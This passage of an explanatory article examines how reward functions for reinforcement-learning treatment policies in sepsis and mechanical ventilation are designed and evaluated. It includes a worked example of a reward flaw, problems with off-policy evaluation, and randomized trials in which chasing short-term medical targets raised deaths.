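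Another option is to reward a fall in the predicted risk of death. Riachi and colleagues describe how Peng and colleagues did this for sepsis, using a model trained to predict death from the patient's current measurements. The prediction covers a longer period than a blood test, but it reflects how doctors treated the patients in the records, so a patient with the same measurements might face a different risk under a new policy.

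### The mixture that other researchers copied

Raghu and colleagues combined the two designs. At the end of the record, the system receives +15 if the patient survived the intensive-care stay and −15 if not. At every earlier step it receives:

r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The first term is a small penalty for a patient who is not getting better. Raghu and colleagues wanted to penalise high SOFA scores, but the penalty is the same for a patient whose score stays at 1 as for one whose score stays at 20.

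The second term rewards improvement in organ function. A fall in the score from 12 to 4 earns +1.0 in total, and a fall from the worst possible score to the best would earn only +3.

The third term concerns lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1, so no single change in lactate can earn or lose more than 2 points. For small changes, tanh is close to the change itself, but tanh(1) is about 0.76 and tanh(4) is about 0.999. Raghu and colleagues added this limit because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average, and they did not want the intermediate rewards to outweigh survival.

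These weights were chosen after several sets had been tried. With them, lactate counts for much more than organ failure. A rise in lactate of 1 millimole per litre lowers the reward by 1.52, as much as a 12-point rise in the SOFA organ-failure score.

*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same two measurements with different weights, also chosen by experiment. Its terms are −0.1 times the current SOFA score, −1 times the change in SOFA and −2 times the tanh of the change in lactate, plus a final reward of +25 or −25. A 1-millimole rise in lactate carries the same immediate penalty as a rise of only 1.5 points in SOFA. The level of organ failure also matters much more. A SOFA score that stays at 10 for six steps lowers the total reward by 6, compared with 0.15 under the original formula. Neither paper gives a medical reason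 for how it weights lactate against organ failure.

Later papers reuse the formula. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, keep it, along with the reward of +15 for surviving the intensive-care stay and −15 for dying during it. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) copies the 2017 weights and adds the intermediate rewards to make training more stable. It names death within 90 days as its main outcome but describes the final reward as +15 for discharge and −15 for death. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, use the same three terms and describe the weights as constants that clinicians set in advance.

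### How a patient can gain reward without getting better

The limit on the lactate term creates a flaw. In an invented example, a patient's lactate jumps by 4 millimoles per litre in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. SOFA stays at the same non-zero score, and rewards are not discounted.

| Step | Change in lactate | Lactate term | Unchanged-SOFA term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
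| 1 | +4 | −2.00 | −0.025 | −2.02 |
| 2 | −1 | +1.52 | −0.025 | +1.50 |
| 3 | −1 | +1.52 | −0.025 | +1.50 |
| 4 | −1 | +1.52 | −0.025 | +1.50 |
| 5 | −1 | +1.52 | −0.025 | +1.50 |
| Total | 0 | about +4.1 | −0.125 | about +4.0 |

After 16 hours or more of raised lactate, the patient ends with the same lactate and SOFA score as at the start, but the system has gained about 4 points. If lactate had stayed steady for all five steps, the total would have been about −0.1. The difference of 4.1 points equals the expected gain from raising the patient's chance of survival by about 14 percentage points, because survival and death are 30 points apart.

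The total also depends on the order of the changes. If lactate rises by 1 in each of four steps and then falls by 4 in a single step, the lactate term totals −4.1 instead of +4.1.

The SOFA change term does not have this problem. With no discount, a rise of 4 points lowers the total reward by 0.5, and a later fall of 4 points raises it by 0.5, whether the fall takes one step or four. The scores in between cancel, or "telescope", as in the shaping proof in the previous section. The lactate term does not telescope because the formula applies tanh to each change separately, so one large rise subtracts less reward than several small falls of the same total size add.

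The lactate term would telescope if it applied tanh to the lactate level first and then took the difference between steps. As Riachi and colleagues note, the mixture as written is not potential-based shaping, so it may change which policy is best.

Capping each change also doesn't cap the total reward. Three of these cycles would take 60 hours and earn about +11.9, not far below the reward for survival.

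This is a flaw in the formula, but the example does not show that a doctor or a learned policy could make a patient's lactate change this way, because lactate depends heavily on the illness.

### Ventilator rewards

A ventilator helps patients who can't breathe adequately on their own. Its settings include the share of oxygen in the air, the size of each breath and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Poor settings can injure the lungs, so researchers have tried to learn better ones from hospital records. The rewards they use differ from study to study as much as those for sepsis do.

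Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, gave their VentAI system +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. They measured survival at 90 days in one database and at hospital discharge in another, which had no 90-day data. VentAI chooses among 343 combinations of three ventilator settings, each with seven levels, during the first 72 hours of ventilation. They suggest that a more specific reward, such as one for avoiding lung injury, might have a closer causal link to these settings, which is a good argument for a shorter-term measure.

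Yu and colleagues rewarded their system for shorter ventilator use. According to Riachi and colleagues, the system decides whether to keep a patient on the ventilator and how much sedative to give. It is penalized for each additional hour of ventilation and for abnormal or rapidly changing vital signs. When it takes a patient off the ventilator, it is rewarded if the removal succeeds and penalized if it fails.

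Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, rewarded target ranges instead. Their system gains points at each step if blood oxygen saturation is between 94% and 98%, and more points if average blood pressure is between 70 and 80 mm Hg. A reading outside its range subtracts half as many points as a reading inside it adds. The final reward depends on whether the patient is alive at hospital discharge, and death subtracts half as many points as survival adds.

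The range reward ignores how far a reading falls outside the range, so a blood pressure of 69 scores the same as one of 40. It can also favour longer ventilation. Each record covers up to 48 hours and ends early if the patient comes off the ventilator, so the system keeps earning points while a patient with good readings stays on it. Yu and colleagues' reward would penalise those additional hours. The system chooses only the settings, so it cannot simply keep a patient on the ventilator, but an early recovery still scores differently under the two formulas.

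The length of a step also affects this reward. Steps normally last four hours, but the researchers split them into shorter steps of at least an hour when oxygen levels or blood acidity became dangerous. Each step earns a separate reward, so an unstable hour can count up to four times as much as a stable one.

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, came closest to rewarding life after hospital. They studied ventilator settings for patients with COVID-19, and their intermediate rewards measure how well the lungs take in oxygen and remove carbon dioxide. The final reward includes survival, length of stay and where the patient went after leaving hospital. The researchers mainly wanted to improve quality of life, which health economists usually measure in quality-adjusted life years, but they had too little data from after discharge,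 so they used the length of the intensive-care stay instead. Many patients would welcome a shorter stay, but its length cannot show whether they can walk, work or live independently a year later.

### Who chose the weights

| Design | Quantity | Window | Who set the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician (sepsis) | survival | 90 days | researchers |
| Peine and colleagues (ventilator) | survival | 90 days or the hospital stay | researchers |
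| Liu, Li and colleagues (sepsis) | change in SOFA, with a penalty for death | four-hour steps | researchers |
| *MedGym* (sepsis) | smoothed SOFA and vasopressor use | a fixed period of simulated treatment | researchers |
| Raghu and colleagues (sepsis) | SOFA, lactate and survival | four-hour steps, then the intensive-care stay | researchers, by experiment |
| Yu and colleagues (ventilator) | vital signs, hours on the machine and successful removal | each step of ventilation | an algorithm, from doctors' past decisions |
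| Liu, Xu and colleagues (ventilator) | oxygen and blood-pressure ranges, and survival | steps of one to four hours, then the hospital stay | researchers, by tuning during training |
| Roggeveen and colleagues (ventilator) | lung function, survival, length of stay and discharge destination | one-hour steps, then the hospital stay | researchers, who tried six balances |

None of these designs took its weights from patients. Yu and colleagues came closest to using someone else's priorities, by having an algorithm search for the weights that best explained doctors' decisions. But Riachi and colleagues report that the policy from these weights matched doctors' sedative doses 54.2% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a policy with seven equal weights. The two sets of weights were very different, so doctors' decisions gave little indication of which was right.

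Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know the right balance between intermediate and final rewards. They trained policies with six relative weights, from 0.25 to 8, and tested each policy under the other five.

### Designs in use in 2026

The 2017 mixture is still in use. Wu and colleagues built SepsisAgent, a language model that proposes doses and checks their likely effects in a learned simulator of patients before making a recommendation. They trained it with Raghu and colleagues' three weights and the same final reward of +15 or −15. They also added penalties of 10 for breaking treatment guidelines and 5 for consulting the simulator repeatedly without reaching a decision.

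Before training, the total is divided by 10 and limited to between −2 and 2, equivalent to limiting the original total to between −20 and 20. This reduces the effect of the lactate flaw. A survivor can gain at most 5 points beyond the 15 for survival, so one lactate cycle would count almost in full but a second would add very little. The limit also weakens the guideline penalty when a patient dies. A death with a guideline violation would score −25 before any other rewards, but the system receives the equivalent of −20.

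Current work also uses step-by-step rewards. *MedGym* keeps lactate out of the reward and uses it as a separate safety measure. This avoids the problem in the worked example, because the system gains nothing when lactate rises and falls again. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) also keeps safety separate from the reward. Its method seeks the highest reward among policies that are very likely to keep the patient within safe limits throughout treatment, including between clinical checks. However, neither design rewards patient outcomes after the treatment period ends.

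Wu and colleagues compare SepsisAgent with both the AI Clinician, which uses the survival-only design, and Raghu and colleagues' method. *MedGym* includes a second task, for dangerously low blood pressure, in which the treatment objective centres on blood pressure itself, the kind of target that Gottesman and colleagues warned about. The task also has separate safety limits, so whether treatment avoids excessive doses of vasopressors depends on which harms those limits cover.

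## What hospital records show when the reward is changed

Researchers can train policies on the same hospital records with different rewards to see how much the reward matters. Because no doctor followed these policies, researchers have to estimate how patients would have fared. They do this with off-policy evaluation, using records of treatment that doctors chose for their own reasons.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

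A common method, importance sampling, relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Each patient gets a weight, and the estimate averages the patients' total rewards using those weights. The weight multiplies together one ratio for every step of treatment:

weight = product over all steps of (chance that the policy picks the recorded dose ÷ chance that doctors pick it)

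If the policy recommends a single dose at each step, the numerator of each ratio is 1 or 0, so a patient drops out of the estimate if the doctor departs from the policy even once. If doctors gave the recommended dose half the time, they would match the policy at all 13 steps for one patient in 8,192, and that patient would carry a weight of 8,192.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used records from 19,275 sepsis patients and held back 3,855 of them to evaluate a learned policy. On average, only 25 of those held back had a weight above zero and so counted toward the estimate. Those 25 had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice left only 167 usable patients.

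Patients whose treatment matched a policy may also have been less ill to begin with. In one version of the method, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than both the doctors and the learned policy. Only patients who received neither treatment could match that policy, and they were at lower risk.

Another way to predict a policy's results is to model how patients respond to treatment. In this study a survivor counted +100 and a death −100, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. Since 21% of patients died, the average reward before discounting was 58. The average record had 13 steps, so the doctors' treatment should score about 30 after discounting. Saving every patient would raise that to about 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require saving everyone and roughly halving their time in intensive care.

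*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) names three assumptions behind estimates of this kind: consistency, positivity and sequential ignorability. For sepsis, consistency means that a recorded dose would have had the same effect if the policy had chosen it. Positivity means that doctors sometimes gave similar patients the doses the policy recommends. Sequential ignorability means that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome.

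The last two assumptions often fail in intensive care. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no records of very sick patients who went without treatment, so it rated withholding treatment above aggressive treatment, which had many recorded deaths.

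### The score depends on a reward that someone chose

Even a perfect estimate would only show how much reward a policy collects. People have to choose that reward, and their choice can determine which policy scores higher. In a hypothetical example, two policies each treat 100 patients. One reward gives +100 for survival and −100 for death, and the other also subtracts 2 points for each day in intensive care.

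| Policy | Survivors | Average stay | Score for survival alone | Score with 2 points off per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 days | 60 | 40 |
| B | 78 | 6 days | 56 | 44 |

A researcher who trained and evaluated policy B with the second reward would accurately report an improvement over A, even though two more patients would have died under B. Better statistics can't settle whether four fewer days for everyone are worth those deaths.

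Roggeveen and colleagues tested how well their ventilator policies perform when the balance of intermediate and final reward changes. They trained 69,120 models on the records of 1,118 Dutch admissions, using the six balances. They derived two policies from each model, one that could recommend any ventilator setting and one that could move only a step at a time from the current setting. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good in the first evaluation. The researchers then scored those policies under the other balances, a procedure they call cross off-policy evaluation, and 44% did poorly.

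This is direct evidence that a good score can depend on the chosen weights. But 44% of the policies would not necessarily harm patients, because a policy that does well only when survival counts heavily might suit a patient who puts survival first. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest choosing both the reward and the policy based on patients' preferences, such as survival or quality of life, and using cross-evaluation to find policies that do well across a range of preferences.

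The 56% that passed are not necessarily safe either. All six balances combine the same measurements, so a policy could pass every test and still leave patients weak for months after they go home. The researchers also tested the policies on only 30% of the admissions, about 335. With so many policies tested on so few patients, some will look good by chance, and retesting them on the same patients with new weights cannot rule that out. One model did well in both rounds but was strongly biased against one combination of high oxygen and moderately high pressure. The researchers found the bias only by inspecting how the model rated each setting, and thought it could disqualify the model from use.

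### Longer-term rewards led to higher doses

If short windows were the main problem, rewarding later outcomes should produce more sensible treatment. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the window matters, using the first 72 hours of intensive care for 7,956 sepsis patients. The study divided this period into one-hour steps and used the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

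Their short-term reward was the hourly change in a patient's prognosis. A separate model predicted the risk of death within 30 days, f, and the reward was the fall in the logarithm of the odds:

r = log[f before ÷ (1 − f before)] − log[f after ÷ (1 − f after)]

The reward is about 0.81 when the risk of death falls from 20% to 10%, and about 0.70 when it falls from 2% to 1%, although the second fall saves one life per hundred patients rather than ten. The formula therefore puts a lot of weight on small improvements in patients who are likely to survive anyway.

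The longer-term rewards combined the SOFA organ-failure score at the end of the stay with survival up to one year after admission. A constant, C, set the balance between them, and at high values survival time determined almost all of the reward. Because off-policy estimates can be very unreliable, Lu and colleagues mainly compared how often each policy recommended each dose. This comparison doesn't need a reward to score the policies, so it avoids the circularity, but it can't show which policy is better.

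Every longer-term reward led the policy to recommend high doses of fluid more often than the short-term reward did. With C at 100, the policy recommended the highest fluid level 40% of the time. The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points, and the recommended doses varied much more across runs under the longer-term rewards. Yet the algorithm's own estimates of how good the policies were came out similar, so they gave no basis for choosing among them.

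These results suggest that a longer window does not by itself fix a bad reward. Too much fluid is risky, so a patient who wants to be alive in a year has no reason to want the highest dose 40% of the time. The more likely explanation is that the algorithm learned poorly from a late outcome. The data for training and tuning covered about 6,400 patients, with one final outcome each. The same data include up to 460,000 hourly changes in prognosis, although changes in the same patient are not independent.

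The short-term policy was not a good standard of care either. It was five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores below 5, and it rarely gave the highest doses to the sickest patients. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models did not account properly for how ill patients were. The reward also gave a lot of credit for small improvements in low-risk patients, which may have added to the problem.

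Other technical choices had similarly large effects. Leaving past treatment out of the patient's state raised the average recommended vasopressor dose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and the fluid dose by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1, probably because the harm from too much fluid builds up and a system with no record of earlier doses cannot account for this. Changing from one-hour to four-hour steps made the policy recommend vasopressors 40% more often. A patient's treatment could therefore depend as much on how an engineer prepared the data as on the outcome the reward was meant to promote.

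Some of the difference in doses between windows could also come from how the researchers selected the policies. They used an off-policy estimate to choose the best of five short-term policies. This was not feasible for the longer-term rewards, so for those they chose the policy that the algorithm itself rated highest.

### Outcomes within the system's control

*medR* gives a reason to prefer earlier outcomes even when data are plentiful. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick patient may die despite excellent treatment. A system that learns only from survival may therefore learn that a dose helped or harmed when it made no difference, which the paper calls superstitious learning. The paper holds that a system should be held responsible only for what it can control, so it counts deaths up to discharge from intensive care rather than deaths within 90 days.

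The argument is strongest for deaths unrelated to the earlier treatment. If a patient dies in a road accident two months later, the death provides no information about the effect of vasopressors. Such deaths are equally common at every dose, so they average out with enough patients, but in a few thousand records they can hide a real effect.

Other late deaths are consequences of treatment. Lu and colleagues point out that vasopressors can have serious long-term effects on the heart and circulation that do not appear in short-term measurements. A reward that stops at discharge from intensive care does not penalize the system for these effects. It also counts a patient who leaves intensive care and dies on an ordinary ward the next day as a success. A cut-off date removes noise from the reward, but it also removes the part of the risk of late death that the system controls.

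*medR* warns that a long window could discourage discharge, but this warning does not fit its sepsis experiment, where the system chose only fluid and vasopressor doses, not when to discharge patients.

The paper trained policies for sepsis (7,501 patients), mechanical ventilation (2,168) and continuous kidney replacement, a slow form of dialysis (857). It compared its own method, in which a language model writes the reward, with a reward for survival alone, a reward for physiology at each step, and a mixture of the two. The table gives the importance-sampling scores, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

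| Treatment policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Kidney replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded treatment | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival alone | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on physiology at each step | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained on a mixture | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| Trained with the *medR* method (GPT-4 version) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Rewarding survival alone produced the worst learned policies for sepsis and ventilation. For kidney replacement, it did about as well as anything else, and the margins of error for all four learned policies overlapped widely.

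The scores come from another reward, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1, that no policy had trained on. But if this reward measures physiology at each step, it will favour policies that learned from rewards that do the same. A low score for the survival-trained policy would then be weak evidence of how many patients would survive. The doctors came last on all three tasks, which could reflect poor treatment decisions, an unreliable estimate or a scoring rule that does not measure what the doctors were trying to do.

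A second test measured how often each policy agreed with the doctors of patients who survived. For sepsis, agreement was 25.4% after training on survival alone and 27.5% after training on either of the other standard rewards. This gap of about two percentage points is weak support for the claim that survival is a poor reward for training, especially because the patients might also have survived with different doses.

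### Stable patients who do not improve

*medR* also warns against simply adding intermediate rewards to a reward for survival. It infers that a system trained this way can earn points by keeping a patient stable without helping them recover. Some formulas allow this, such as the ventilator reward in the previous section that gives points for every step in range.

The evidence that policies behave this way is thin. The paper relies mainly on three criteria that its authors designed and applied to records of doctors' treatment. One measures how closely a reward follows survival and organ function. Another, called competence, measures how closely it follows improvement in the patient's condition, minus a penalty for larger doses. The mixtures did well on survival but badly on competence, which shows that they give little credit for efficient recovery. However, the researchers did not observe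 a policy holding a patient in a stable state.

As its formula is written in the paper, the survival criterion favours the same lack of change that the paper criticises. A patient earns credit at each step where the SOFA score is within 2 points of its value at admission, so a patient whose score improves from 10 to 6 loses that credit, while one who stays at 10 keeps it.

The table gives little support to the paper's further claim that the mixtures scored low in ventilation and kidney replacement. In ventilation, the mixture scored slightly higher than either component alone, and in kidney replacement it scored within one point of the best policy.

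The proposed remedy, the *medR* reward, is sound in principle. It depends on changes in a health score rather than on the score's level, so a patient who stays the same receives almost no reward. The health score also counts for less as time passes, which encourages early recovery, and each dose carries a penalty. However, the reward does not include survival, which is used only to choose among candidate formulas. The changes add up to the difference between the patient's condition at the start and end of the record, and the total reward is that difference minus the penalties for treatment. Later outcomes count only if the final measurements predict them.

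### A reward learned from discharge summaries

Survival and blood tests both leave out much of what happens to a patient, such as whether a survivor will need dialysis for life. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to recover this information from the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital.

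They used 25,370 intensive-care stays. A language model read each summary and rated the stay from 1 to 5:

- 1: death after a rapid and possibly preventable decline
- 2: death after a long or largely irreversible decline
- 3: survival with severe lasting problems or close to death
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

The researchers then paired stays with different ratings and trained a reward function to give the better stay a higher total. In the basic form of this method, the chance that stay i ranks above stay j depends on the difference between their totals, Rᵢ and Rⱼ:

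P(i ranks above j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

A difference of 1 gives a chance of 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Pairs counted more in training if their ratings were far apart and if both summaries contained a lot of information about sepsis treatment. The resulting reward for each four-hour step reflects a judgement about the whole stay, and a system can use it without reading any notes.

Three clinicians checked 150 of the summaries. The model agreed with a clinician on the rating 72% of the time, while two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the ratings among patients and trained again, the reward's links to patients' outcomes almost disappeared, so those links had come from the summaries.

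The table shows how the total under each reward correlated with outcomes, from −1 to 1. A good reward should correlate positively with recovery and negatively with death and treatment burden. Days without organ support are days in the first week when the patient was alive and not on vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. The discharge score runs from 0 (death or discharge to a hospice) to 7 (discharge home). NEWS2 is an early-warning score based on vital signs.

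| Reward | Days without organ support | Discharge score | Death in hospital | Vasopressor use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.57 | −0.30 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.64 | −0.15 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.63 | −0.08 |
| NEWS2 and survival | 0.22 | 0.41 | −0.48 | −0.17 |

The learned reward correlated more strongly with recovery and treatment burden than the other rewards did, but slightly less strongly with death than the two rewards that focus on it most. The pattern was the same in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. There, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.74 with days without organ support and −0.69 with death, compared with 0.68 and −0.76 for the reward based on survival alone.

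NEWS2 also gives a reward at every step, but it did worse than the learned reward on most metrics. The learned reward's advantage therefore depends on what it measures as well as how often it is given.

Some of the advantage comes from how the researchers built the reward. They told the language model to consider organ failure, dialysis and where the patient went after discharge, and two of the outcomes in the table measure much the same things. Testing against recorded outcomes instead of another reward makes the test less circular, but someone still chose which outcomes to include.

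Tan and colleagues also trained a policy on each reward. They measured how far each policy's recommended doses were from the doctors' doses, and whether patients did worse when the gap was larger. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity at the start. They chose this method because standard off-policy evaluation could not fairly compare policies with different objectives.

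Each standard deviation of extra distance from the summary-based policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days without organ support and 7.8 more hours of shock. For the survival-based policy, the figures were 0.62 days and 5.1 hours. For both policies, the same increase in distance was associated with odds of death about 1.6 times as high.

Gottesman and colleagues had shown how an earlier version of this method can mislead. They plotted deaths against the difference between the doses patients received and the doses a learned policy recommended, and patients with the smallest difference survived most often. They got the same kind of curve for a random policy and for a policy of never treating anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so almost any policy that recommends low doses will appear to save lives.

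The adjustment for severity helps with this, but it covers only how ill patients were at the start, so it misses those who got worse later and then received more drugs. Tan and colleagues also checked a random policy. Distance from that policy had no clear link with death in the main data, but in Amsterdam greater distance went with more deaths. They did not report the more demanding check, a policy of never treating.

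The finding on treatment burden needs the same caution, because the summary-based policy tends to recommend minimal treatment for milder cases. Patients who received large doses will automatically be far from those recommendations, so distance would be linked to drug use to some extent even if the policy had no merit.

The ratings also reflect judgements that a patient might reject. A rapid and possibly preventable death ranks below a prolonged one, which makes sense for judging doctors, but some people would rather die quickly. The instructions strongly favour a rating of 3 for a patient who moves to hospice care, even if the patient wanted that. Discharge summaries are clinicians' accounts of a stay and end when the patient leaves, so they can't show whether the patient returned to work or thought the treatment had been worth it.

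### The case for short and long windows

The records support using short-term rewards mainly as a way to learn. Suppose a better dose lowers deaths from 30% to 28%. A randomized trial would need about 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for significance. If the dose also improved an early measurement by a quarter of a standard deviation, about 250 patients in each group would be enough to detect that. Learning a policy requires comparing many doses in many kinds of patients, so a few thousand deaths and survivals provide little information about each comparison. The unstable policies that Lu and colleagues found fit this explanation.

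The argument for longer-term rewards is that they better reflect how patients fare in the end. Survival to discharge doesn't distinguish a good recovery from a poor one, and early measurements miss harm that builds up or appears late. Lu and colleagues treat long-term benefit as the real aim and short-term rewards as a practical substitute. Their experiment shows that short-term rewards are easier to learn from, but not that they lead to the right treatment.

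A reward can also be given early and still reflect later outcomes. The hourly reward in Lu and colleagues' experiment came from a forecast of death within 30 days, and the reward based on discharge summaries reflects a judgement about the whole hospital stay. Both give the system frequent feedback without making a blood test result the goal. With any forecast based on past treatment, though, a new policy might improve the signs that predict recovery without improving recovery itself.

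More frequent rewards also do not reduce confounding, which comes from hidden differences between patients who received different treatments. A doctor may give more fluid because a patient's skin looks mottled, which the database does not record. If that patient's lactate then rises, the fluid will look harmful in the records within hours, just as it would after weeks if the patient died.

The sepsis studies are not fully independent. Lu and colleagues, *medR* and the main analysis by Tan and colleagues all used records from the same Boston hospital, in some cases from the same years, so they probably share many patients. If doctors there had unusual habits, all three studies would reflect them.

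None of these policies was used to treat patients, and the records contain little about life after hospital. One-year survival was the longest-term outcome in any of the rewards, and it was used to train policies, not to check whether anyone had benefited.

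## Randomized trials of short-term medical targets

Randomized trials assign treatments by chance, which avoids the main weakness of hospital records. Since the 1980s, doctors in many trials have pursued a measurable target, such as a steadier heart rhythm or lower blood sugar, and researchers have then counted deaths. Several of these targets resemble the quantities used to reward learned treatment policies.

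### Better readings and more deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors first tried to find which of three drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, checking the results with a portable heart monitor. Of the 2,309 patients who began this phase, 1,727 had their extra beats suppressed and were then randomly assigned to receive either a real drug or a placebo.

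For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 56 of 730 patients (7.7%) died within an average of 10 months, compared with 22 of 725 (3.0%) on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated.

The drugs probably made dangerous rhythms more likely in damaged hearts. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) attributes the deaths to heart muscle that was scarred or still short of blood. But in the final count, deaths from other heart problems also rose from 5 to 17, mostly because more patients died of shock after another heart attack. The investigators said they did not know the mechanism. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have since applied the result too widely, to patients with heart conditions that CAST did not study.

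A second trial, ACCORD, tested a target for glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. People with diabetes who have higher HbA1c also have more heart attacks and strokes. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, 2008) randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to a target HbA1c of either below 6.0% or between 7.0% and 7.9%.

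The intensive group reached 6.4% and the standard group reached 7.5%. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The researchers then stopped the intensive treatment. They found no clear difference in the main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart and circulatory disease.

Nobody has established why more people died. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* (2026) describes low blood sugar as a suspected cause, and severe episodes were about three times as common in the intensive group. However, NEJM Journal Watch reports that low blood sugar could explain few of the deaths. It also describes a later analysis that found a higher risk from intensive treatment only in patients whose HbA1c averaged above 7%. One possible explanation is that doctors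 kept adding drugs when the reading would not fall. A policy rewarded for getting close to a target would also have an incentive to keep adding drugs. But the analysis grouped patients by how they responded to treatment, not at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The intensive target did help with another outcome that patients care about, diabetic eye disease. In ACCORD's eye study, the disease got worse over four years in 7.3% of the intensive group, compared with 10.4% of the standard group. Choosing the intensive target would mean accepting about one more death per hundred people in return for about three fewer cases of worsening eye disease. Most people would probably refuse that trade, but they could not learn about it from HbA1c alone.

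In septic shock, the third example, the body makes too much nitric oxide, which relaxes the blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. The drug 546C88 blocks the enzyme that produces nitric oxide. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* (Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial of 312 patients, which found that the drug helped resolve shock within 72 hours. The drug also reduced how much blood the heart pumped and how much oxygen it delivered, but the trial's main measure of success did not include either effect.

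In the larger trial that followed (Lopez and colleagues, 2004), doctors adjusted each patient's infusion to keep average blood pressure between 70 and 90 mm Hg while they tried to withdraw other vasopressors. Within 28 days, 59% of patients on the drug died, compared with 49% on placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after enrolling 797 patients. According to *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock*, most of the additional deaths came from failure of the heart and circulation, possibly because the drug narrowed the blood vessels too much.

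A reward based on the SOFA organ-failure score could have favoured 546C88. The score adds points for norepinephrine and a few similar drugs, but not for 546C88. Replacing norepinephrine with 546C88 at the same blood pressure would therefore immediately lower, and so improve, the score.

Other intensive-care trials ended the same way. *Trials in adult critical care that show increased mortality* lists ten trials in which the new treatment significantly raised deaths, including one that aimed for high oxygen delivery. In NICE-SUGAR (2009), another trial on the list, with 6,104 patients, aiming for near-normal blood sugar raised deaths within 90 days from 24.9% to 27.5%.

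### Larger breaths and better early oxygen levels

The best-known ventilator trial compared two breath sizes in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe lung injury) or a milder form of it. *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) reports that 39.8% of patients died with traditional breaths of 12 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, compared with 31.0% with breaths of 6 millilitres per kilogram. The researchers stopped the trial after 861 patients because the difference was clear.

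Early readings of oxygen and carbon dioxide were better with larger breaths. On the first day, the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air supplied, where higher is better, averaged 176 with larger breaths and 158 with smaller ones. *Acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Wiedemann and Arroliga, 2000) reports that the smaller breaths also left slightly more carbon dioxide in the blood. Kidney function was the same in both groups for the first four days, then began to differ. A reward based on oxygen and carbon dioxide levels over the first few days, like the intermediate rewards that Roggeveen and colleagues used for ventilators, would therefore have favoured the treatment with more deaths.

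Wiedemann and Arroliga, who both worked on the trial, say the likely reason is that a large breath overstretches the small part of an injured lung that is still healthy. This causes inflammation that spreads through the blood and damages other organs. Lung failure itself causes only about 16% of deaths from the syndrome, so improving oxygen levels addresses a small part of the danger.

Interleukin-6, a sign of inflammation in the blood, would have correctly indicated early on that smaller breaths were better. It fell in both groups during the first few days but fell further with smaller breaths. Oxygen was therefore a poor target more because it missed the main cause of death than because doctors could measure it early.

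### Lactate and skin refill time in septic shock

The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial (2019) also directly tested lactate, a blood measurement that many sepsis rewards weight heavily, as a treatment target. It compared lactate with a much simpler sign, the number of seconds a patient's fingertip takes to regain its colour after a doctor presses it until it turns pale. A slow return suggests that too little blood is reaching the skin.

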